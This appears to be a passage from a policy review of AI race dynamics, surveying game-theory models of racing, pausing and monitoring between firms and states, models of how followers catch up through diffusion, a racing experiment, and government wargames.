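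This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured *m*. The authors expect it to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the second case, since developers keep getting better models from methods they already understand. That would favour secrecy. But several companies have frontier models, and carelessness by any of them could cause a disaster. When the authors made the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, both states took less care, whatever they knew about each other.

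### Racing until it is too dangerous

A company can adjust its level of caution as it watches its rivals, and can stop when they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

Development creates a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on the leading firm's technology and usually grows as that technology advances. Once both firms stop developing, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

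A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Suppose a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent. If its rival has stopped, the firm will carry on until the hazard reaches 50 per cent a year, because below that level development adds more to its expected profits than it puts at risk.

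Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will go beyond this point. A firm left racing alone at this point would want to stop, so a firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Both firms do better by stopping together than by going on, so they stop. They will go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started. With these profit figures, that minimum is the same as the maximum.

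Perfect visibility limits the race, but the firms still stop later than they should. When both develop for a year, each firm's profit rises by only 25 per cent, because it gains 50 per cent from its own work and loses 25 per cent to its rival's. Both would therefore do better to stop when the hazard reached 25 per cent. If the hazard doubles every year, competition keeps them going for one year too long, and that year carries about a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

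Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that has stopped loses ground, and its rival's work still risks disaster. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone. In one equilibrium, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop also exist. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, at least if the losses from a rival's progress do not fade away. But each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may go too far before stopping. The faster the news, the smaller this overshoot.

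The paper's numerical example uses the profit rates above, has firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and assumes a constant hazard that gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. If the rates are annual, never stopping is an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, so rivals who are sure that each will act sensibly need very little surveillance.

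### Why faster detection can hurt

Rivals are seldom that sure. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a chance that the other firm is of a kind that will never stop, whatever happens. They call the probability that it is rational "trust", and they find three zones. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the zones are:

- **Low trust, below about 9 per cent.** Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
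- **Medium trust, from about 9 to 17 per cent.** The firms may both stop at once, or both race for ever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust, above about 17 per cent.** A firm may be willing to stop first, so endless racing becomes less likely. If each firm gives the other an even chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

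These percentages are surprisingly low because the hazard is extreme, which makes even a small chance of ending the race worth taking. If the chance of disaster within a year is 45 per cent instead of 63, then under the paper's formulas, trust must reach about 38 per cent before any stop is possible.

Faster detection can do harm at some levels of trust, because the firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it weakens an agreement to stop on a fixed date, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

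Suppose two firms have agreed to stop today, and each thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. Each firm can keep its word, or it can race on until it sees that the other has stopped. If the rival never stops, racing on is better by about 0.44 years' worth of current profits. If the rival does stop, racing on risks disaster for no gain. When a firm takes 40 months on average to see that its rival has stopped, this mistake costs 5.6 years' worth of profits, which is enough to make the firm keep its word. When it takes 12 months, the mistake costs only 3.1 years' worth, so both firms wait for proof and neither stops.

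| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Will a firm stop on the agreed date without proof? | Will a firm stop first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | Yes | No | Both stop at once, or both race for ever |
| 12 months | No | No | Both race for ever |
| 6 months | No | Yes | One can stop and the other follow |

At this level of trust, any average delay between about 7 and 28 months leads to disaster in every equilibrium. A government that improved its monitoring from poor to fair could therefore make things worse, unless it kept improving it until it was good. Even good monitoring would not guarantee success. With a six-month delay, the model's upper limit on the probability of endless racing is about 90 per cent, even if both firms are rational. With instant news, the limit falls to 30 per cent. When trust is this low, raising trust helps more than speeding up the news.

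The argument depends on disaster being possible only while somebody is developing the technology. If the models that firms already have stay dangerous, stopping does not remove the risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how fast the risk is growing, not how large it is. A high but steady risk would not stop them, because they would face it even if they stopped.

### Pauses that a firm can reverse

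After Amodei's essay appeared, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote a second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which each firm can slow down, pause, restart or speed up whenever it likes. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI can. There is risk only when the leading firm's technology goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing together only as fast as safety research does.

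The firms race if the hazard they would face by racing is low. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and pacing is sustained by the threat that a firm will race if it sees its rival speed up.

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a firm can break the agreement without anyone noticing at first. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. This example uses the same profit rates as before and assumes a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, safety research that advances half as fast as AI can, and a hazard that is the same however far the firms go beyond what is safe. If the hazard is 20 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to about four and a half years, by the paper's formula. At 15 per cent the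 limit is 14 months, and at 13 per cent it is less than three months. Below 12.5 per cent, pacing fails even if firms reveal their models immediately.

In the later model, openness about internal progress can only help, because each firm knows the other is rational and either can resume racing if the other cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, openness can do harm because each firm doubts that the other will ever stop and cannot take back its own stop. The later paper concludes that firms could gain by committing to reveal progress before release, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, work inside the company. This resembles the first step in Amodei's proposal. However, racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so evaluators make pacing possible but do not guarantee it.

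### Four outcomes for two states

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory to a team with the greatest enmity. A government might think that losing control of AI would be far worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this in a model of two states deciding whether to build superintelligence. Each state makes a single choice, to race or to pause. Pausing is completely safe, while the AI of a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. The rest depends on four quantities:

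- the leader's advantage in capability, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits and 1 if it gets nothing;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of a safe victory, which is 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is high if a small lead in capability says little about who will succeed.

The last of these is decisiveness turned upside down, since σ is 1/*m* in the formula of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

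There are four possible outcomes. If *C* is low, both states race. If it is high, both pause. In between, the result depends on how close they are. States that are nearly level may both be willing to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause on its own, because it will probably win anyway and fears a disaster more than defeat. The follower, seeing a chance to overtake, races. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, the paper's formulas give the following:

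| Cost of losing control, *C* | States are level | Leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause only with trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both pause only with trust | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The results are sensitive to σ. When two states are level, *C* must exceed about 2.2 before each will pause whatever the other does. Halving σ to 0.1 raises this threshold to about 8.9. A race that rewards small advantages is hard to stop even when both sides fear the result, which agrees with Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's findings about decisive races.

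Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people think. They cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern among researchers and the public, but the estimates that matter are those of the people in charge. Four months after the paper appeared, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins AI wins. The 15 per cent figure is also a judgment, based on surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely.

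The model assumes that both states know how large the gap is. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, following Armstrong and colleagues, that a moratorium would be easier if the states did not know this, but they have not worked this out. Their model also does not cover how either state would know that the other had paused.

### Hiding a position and hiding a stop

Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in openness, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found a danger in secrecy. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two pairs of models concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the hidden information is how capable each team is, and two equally capable teams have less reason to undercut each other's precautions if they do not know they are level. In *Racing to Ruin*, it is whether a rival is still racing, and a firm that cannot find this out may never dare to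 stop.

The models also differ in what racers can do with what they learn. If a team's only choice is how cautious to be, and it chooses once, it will cut corners when it learns that a rival is close. A firm that can react to its rival over time can stop when it learns that the rival has stopped. Secrecy about progress may therefore make racers more cautious when no deal is possible, but prevent a deal that would end the race when one is possible.

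In principle, a country could hide its position in the race and still show that it had stopped. Inspectors might confirm that its largest data centres were not training new models, and keep secret how good its existing models were. If the conjecture of Roussel and colleagues is right, hiding positions while verifying that countries have stopped would be best for a moratorium.

But hiding a position has a drawback too. In the table of four outcomes, when *C* is 2, two evenly matched states need trust to pause, but a leader and a follower who both know there is a clear gap will pause without it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager likewise found that a state that can see it is far behind takes fewer risks. Nobody knows how to convert months into the units of these models, so it is hard to say whether China's lag of about half a year is a large gap or a small one.

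In practice, a racer may also be unable to show that it has stopped without revealing more. Gan, whose model likewise relies on monitoring to deter secret advances, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's calculations count only the resources that monitoring uses and leave out this security risk. In AI, for example, an inspector who knows enough about a training run to confirm that it has stopped may also learn how it worked, and could take that knowledge home to a follower.

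## Models of how a follower catches up

Training methods already diffuse, and an inspector who takes one home would add to that diffusion. Gan's model of a pause treats all routes of diffusion as a single flow, so it can be used to calculate what a leader would gain by hiding its methods.

### A gap that closes more and more slowly

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and would reach 1 in 18 months at full speed. The follower starts six months behind, which puts it 0.0585 below the leader. This capability gap is small because progress is slow at first and speeds up later.

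Each month the follower advances by

*a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the remaining gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. In Gan's main scenario δ is 0.106. At the start, diffusion therefore adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or 0.0062, a month. The follower's own research adds only 0.00141, so about 81 per cent of its progress comes from the leader.

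If the leader halts, δ*G* shrinks with the gap. As long as *a* stays constant, the catch-up time is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers δ*G*/*a* is 4.4, the logarithm of 5.4 is 1.69, and dividing by 0.106 gives about 16 months. The follower closes 58 per cent of the gap in the first six months and 31 per cent in the next six, but needs almost four more months for the rest.

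Perfect secrecy would make δ zero. The follower would then take about 41 months to cover the whole distance at 0.00141 a month.

Both figures are too high, because *a* does not stay constant. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. The follower's improving models also help its researchers a little. With this growth, the 16 months become 12, the catch-up time that Gan chose the numbers to match. For a follower that learns nothing from the leader, Gan's formula gives about 20 months instead of 41. The longer time falls more because compute has more time to grow. Perfect secrecy would give a halted leader about eight extra months instead of 25.

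A leader that keeps advancing would gain more from secrecy, because without diffusion the follower would immediately slow to one-fifth of its speed and the gap would widen every month.

### Where the 81 per cent comes from

Gan calculated the 81 per cent as the amount of diffusion that would make both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time true; nobody has measured it. Those two judgments come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which put the American lead at "about 4-8 months". The group expected catching up to take longer than that because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The 81 per cent therefore quantifies the group's belief and is not separate evidence for it.

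The number is also sensitive to small changes in those judgments. In the constant-speed version, the catch-up time divided by the lag is

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is δ*G*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research. If the catch-up time is a year, a lag of four months implies that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and a lag of eight months implies 58 per cent. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is eight, the share falls to about 45 per cent.

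In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is as fast as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Estimates of national computing power offer a rough check on that figure. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which would give China about 6 per cent. On Gan's assumptions, a follower with that much would get closer to 60 per cent of its progress from diffusion and would catch up in about nine months. However, this check compares whole countries and assumes that both get equally good research out of a chip. If American firms have better secret methods, Chinese firms get less from each chip, and Gan's lower figure may be nearer the truth.

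The assumption that a follower learns in proportion to the gap is plausible but also untested. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, make a similar assumption about distillation alone. In their model, a company that buys *n* tokens (pieces of text) from the leader's model can train one of quality

*q*max − *k*/*n*^*t*,

where *q*max is below the quality of the leader's model, *k* is a positive constant and *t* is between 0 and 1. Each extra token helps less than the one before, and no number of tokens is enough to draw level. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail competitors, which fits Gan's assumption, but developers may simply work harder on their weak subjects.

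### A follower with more compute

Secrecy helps the leader less if the follower has plenty of compute. Gan recalculates the catch-up time for followers that are all six months behind but rely less and less on diffusion:

| Follower's effective compute, as a share of the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
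| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

The leader had half its present compute six months ago. A follower that is six months behind and has that much compute now can make the same progress in six months, without any help. If it has all of the leader's present compute, it needs only 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had while making that progress.

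A leader can therefore try to slow the follower's own research, for example by restricting chip sales, or to reduce diffusion through better security. In the constant-speed example, halving either *a* or δ adds about six months to the catch-up time. In the full model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

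These cuts would not be equally hard to make, and Gan does not estimate how hard each would be. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, cutting speed by a quarter requires cutting compute by 44 per cent. Nobody knows how much security it would take to halve diffusion, because it happens through so many routes.

Sen and colleagues suggest two remedies for distillation. If heavier use of the leader's model raises the risk of detection, a large enough fine will stop distillation completely. If the leader cannot detect distillation, it can release a smaller, cheaper model of its own and take the copier's customers. Both remedies are suited to stopping a rival that wants to make money. But a court in California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing, and a government that wants AI for its security may be willing to fund its development at a loss.

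### A leader that slows down

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. Gan calculates that the leader could do this using less than 1 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it used half a per cent for capability research and a quarter for safety, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

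The minimum is a risky target, because it would leave the follower close behind and the leader with almost no time to react. The timing of a slowdown matters too. In one of Gan's scenarios, a government caps the monthly risk that its own companies may run. The cap slows them most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and a racing follower catches up. The total chance of catastrophe then rises from 80 to 97 per cent. These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's guess that catastrophe is 75 per cent likely if the leader alone races at full speed, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

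The AI Futures Project sees another advantage in slowing down. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state's spies, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed their research while improving their security, they might have a larger lead by the time the lead mattered. This argument works only if security improves faster than China closes the gap.

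### The agreement clock

Gan shows that an agreement between both countries to pause becomes harder to keep over time even if nobody cheats, because the countries go on acquiring chips. After two years each has 16 times as much compute as at the start, enough to do research four times as fast. The capability gap has not changed, but a follower that started to cheat would close it much sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that needs ten months to discover cheating would discover it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time falls from 4.4 months to 1.2 over the two years.

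Gan calls this the agreement clock and works out when it would end a pause. The example gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that cheats without the other responding in time.

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing too, and the cheating country's payoff is only 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of this reaches 32 per cent, because the expected payoff is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2). At the start of the pause, when the leader has 12 months to respond, monitoring is good enough if it takes an average of 31 months to detect cheating. After two years, the average must be no more than 15 months, and monitoring that fast costs about twice as much.

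Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, and neither will pay more than that for monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost passes this limit after 18.9 months. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
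| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until too little of the planned 36-month pause remained for cheating to be worthwhile before the restart. Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides.

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposal, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's example suggests that such a pause would be difficult, but it cannot show that a pause is impossible, because its payoffs are not based on evidence.

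A further assumption is that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader. It then slows down because it has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

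Gan also takes the growth of compute as given, but two countries that could count each other's chips might limit them too, which would slow that growth. The AI Futures Project worries about the same build-up because all the compute left idle under an agreement could suddenly go into research if the agreement collapsed.

### Sharing in return for restraint

In the models so far, the leader tries to prevent diffusion, but a leader could also share knowledge on purpose, in exchange for a follower staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

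In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings some benefit, and a state benefits more from knowledge that its rival lacks. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to "transformative AI". The first state to reach it gains a permanent advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

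Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts research, both go back to what they would do without a bargain, which may be an all-out race. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the follower gets tested technology for free but gives up its chance of coming first.

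Whether a leader and a follower would both choose to share discoveries instead of racing depends on how far behind the follower is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, states have a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period of research, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of bringing transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both sides prefer sharing only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to race because it might well overtake. A leader that is three or more ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

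Lower stakes do not help the two sides reach a bargain. If the loss from defeat is 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer it. A follower that is far enough behind may drop out without being paid when ordinary discoveries have low value, but no bargain works at any gap when their value is very high. Frontier AI already earns a great deal of money, and developers keep building it even when they are far behind, so the case in which the follower drops out unpaid does not seem to apply.

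Paying the follower in cash can also work, but a follower that takes the money and does no research falls further behind. Eventually its threat to race is no longer credible, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. This advantage of sharing is greatest when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

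The bargain can survive some secrecy. The follower may comply even if the leader cannot see whether it is doing research, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement may break down by bad luck, since a leader that has discovered nothing new may run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

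Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and the superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, although alliances with nuclear powers also explain part of this. The evidence on sharing is mixed. Some studies find that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also finds that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

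AI would make the bargain harder in two ways. First, dangerous AI research is hard to tell apart from civilian work, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Second, the bargain offers the follower a steady supply of slightly old discoveries, and if Gan's scenario is anywhere near right, China already gets much of that through diffusion without promising anything. The United States would have to stop its methods from leaking before it could trade them for restraint.

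## Experiments and role-played races

In the game-theory models, racers are assumed to work out what is best for them and then do it. Researchers can check whether people behave this way by paying them to race, or by having experienced people play governments and companies in an invented crisis. Neither method has yet produced much evidence about AI.

### Copying whoever does best

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer model of 100 developers that race one another in pairs. A developer can always work safely, never work safely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe work is faster by a factor *s*, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating the best one, so the higher-earning strategies spread.

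Suppose the finish is near and the prize is so large that nothing else matters. If everybody works unsafely, the prize arrives *s* times as fast, but each developer avoids a setback only with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better by being careful when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread. An unsafe developer wins outright against a safe rival and shares the prize with an unsafe one. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, the unsafe developer can expect three times as large a share, so safety spreads only when

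*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe work spreads even though all developers would earn more if they all worked safely. At a risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers take over in a short race but lose out in a very long one, where ordinary earnings during the race count for more than the prize.

### Racing for two pounds

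Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished the experiment. The players were 28 years old on average, and 44 per cent were South African. Each played a company in a technological race against one other company, under these rules:

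- **Moves.** In each round, both players choose Safe, which advances them one step, or Unsafe, which advances them 1.5 steps.
- **Points.** Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- **Length.** The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.
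- **Prize.** Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 points each.
- **Setback.** A player who wins or ties may lose all their points from the race. The chance of this is the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The prize is much larger than anything players earn during the race. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and, even in the 90 per cent group, runs only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, so their expected score is about 99 points. But if both players in that group choose Unsafe every time, each has an expected score of only about 7 points.

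Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected taste for risk to affect how often players chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a very risky bet, and this choice did not predict how they raced.

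The first result fits poorly with the 2019 model, in which a 60 per cent risk leads to carelessness and a 90 per cent risk leads to caution, although the two races differ in their details. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group facing a 10 per cent risk, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The lower risk may not explain that rate. South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group but 23 per cent of the group facing a 60 per cent risk, and the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

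Fernández Domingos and Han also revised the 2019 model by adding developers that start unsafely and then copy their rivals. The new version reproduces the overall pattern of choices, but they added this strategy after seeing that many players behaved that way. The model fits best when developers have only a weak tendency to copy success. Under the paper's formula, a developer comparing two strategies chooses one that earns 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time.

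### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made after the first round. They had not planned these analyses in advance, which makes it more likely that some findings are due to chance.

The rival's previous move mattered most to a player's choice. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 70 per cent. However, the size of this effect depends on the analysis. Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds were 1.8 times as high in the main analysis. They were only 1.3 times as high in a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

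The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the effect of being behind depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | Up 34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | Up 8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | Down 16% |
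| Both chose Unsafe | Down 19% |

Only the first of these figures has a reported significance test, and the result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048, when the usual threshold is 0.05). It is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out whether the player began the race with Unsafe. The effect is also modest. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 57 per cent of the time when one step behind.

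A player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, so those who did were often the more cautious players. This difference in caution could hide a real effect of falling behind, and it may explain why the figures change direction in the last two rows. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The rules also gave a player who expected to lose no reason to choose Safe, because unsafe moves always earned more points and only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster hurts the loser too, and a follower that can see it is far behind may become more careful.

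American chip restrictions are meant to widen the gap with China, but if falling behind makes a developer reckless, a larger American lead could make Chinese AI more dangerous. The experiment only slightly supports this worry, because its gaps grew by at most half a step a round and a player could close one by taking more risks than the rival. A Chinese company that lacks chips cannot make up for them just by skipping safety tests. Whether it would try probably depends on how much its leaders think they would lose by coming second, compared with an accident.

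The experiment somewhat better supports a different worry, that carelessness spreads from one racer to another. If it does, a follower that sees the leader cutting corners may do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest more transparency and monitoring as remedies. They tested neither, since every player could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. An experiment that hid the rival's progress from half the pairs could test whether secrecy makes racers more careful, as some of the models predict.

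### Governments around a table

A twenty-minute experiment that pays participants two pounds cannot reproduce the pressures on a government. Role-playing exercises offer choices closer to those a government faces, but they usually lack the controls that make an experiment informative. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reserves the term "analytic" for wargames whose designers control the conditions, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis. Other games are meant for teaching or exploring what might happen.

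Intelligence Rising is an exploratory exercise that began in 2018 with a loose structure and gained firmer rules the next year. Players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

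The American team's decision is some evidence of what people with this background would consider doing, but the greater danger to Taiwan came from the moderator, so it is not evidence. Likewise, if a game lets one team steal another's research, its designers decide how often theft succeeds. The three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising have drawn lessons from the sessions they ran between 2020 and 2024, and an independent interviewer collected their views. These lessons are the impressions of people who know the game well, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

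RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. RAND's Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions, which used nine scenarios and averaged about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

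RAND ran "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to a race, six times, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results. The players, who advise the American president, first learn from US intelligence agencies that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support.

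The players disagreed about how to respond, largely because they disagreed about what AGI would do. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

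This fits Katzke and Futerman's account of the argument for racing, which starts from the premise that AI may give one state a decisive advantage. But the players brought these beliefs with them, and those who already distrusted China may have been more likely to believe in such an advantage. RAND could separate the effect of this belief from that of distrust by telling half the groups that a lead in AGI would last and the other half that rivals would catch up within months. The exercise also covers only one side of the security dilemma, since the scenario fixes China's actions and the players act only for the United States.

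The players wanted the government to become better at judging technical claims about China's timetable and the American company's breakthrough, and they did not simply assume the worst about what they could not see. Their wish is sensible but hard to act on in a crisis, when a government may have to decide before it has the information.

RAND Europe has held exercises with more senior participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members. The crisis began when criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks, so the exercises are better evidence of how officials might handle misuse than of whether they would race.

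In another RAND scenario, "Viral Uplift", players act as the US National Security Council during a biological crisis that AI has helped to cause. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and the players prioritised medical countermeasures, threat detection and work with private companies. The full report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, also proposes that the government monitor the spread of AI capabilities and strengthen its counterintelligence, so it does not treat efforts to limit that spread as pointless. The doubts about containment may be justified, but they are informed opinion, because the organisers of a two-hour exercise decide how fast a capability spreads in it.

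## What earlier secret technologies show

History is a partial check on those opinions. Several governments have tried to keep an important technology to themselves, and records they opened decades later show when rivals got it and sometimes how. The historical record overrepresents failures, though, because historians don't know about secrets that nobody has stolen, rediscovered or released, and so cannot count them as successes.

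### What the Manhattan Project hid and published

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. Its director, General Leslie Groves, tried to hide the work from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union (then an ally) and most people on his own side. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of early atomic spying, says that Groves feared Congress would discover the project's budget and cut off the money. The project stayed secret at home and from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, partly because the FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and were hostile to each other.

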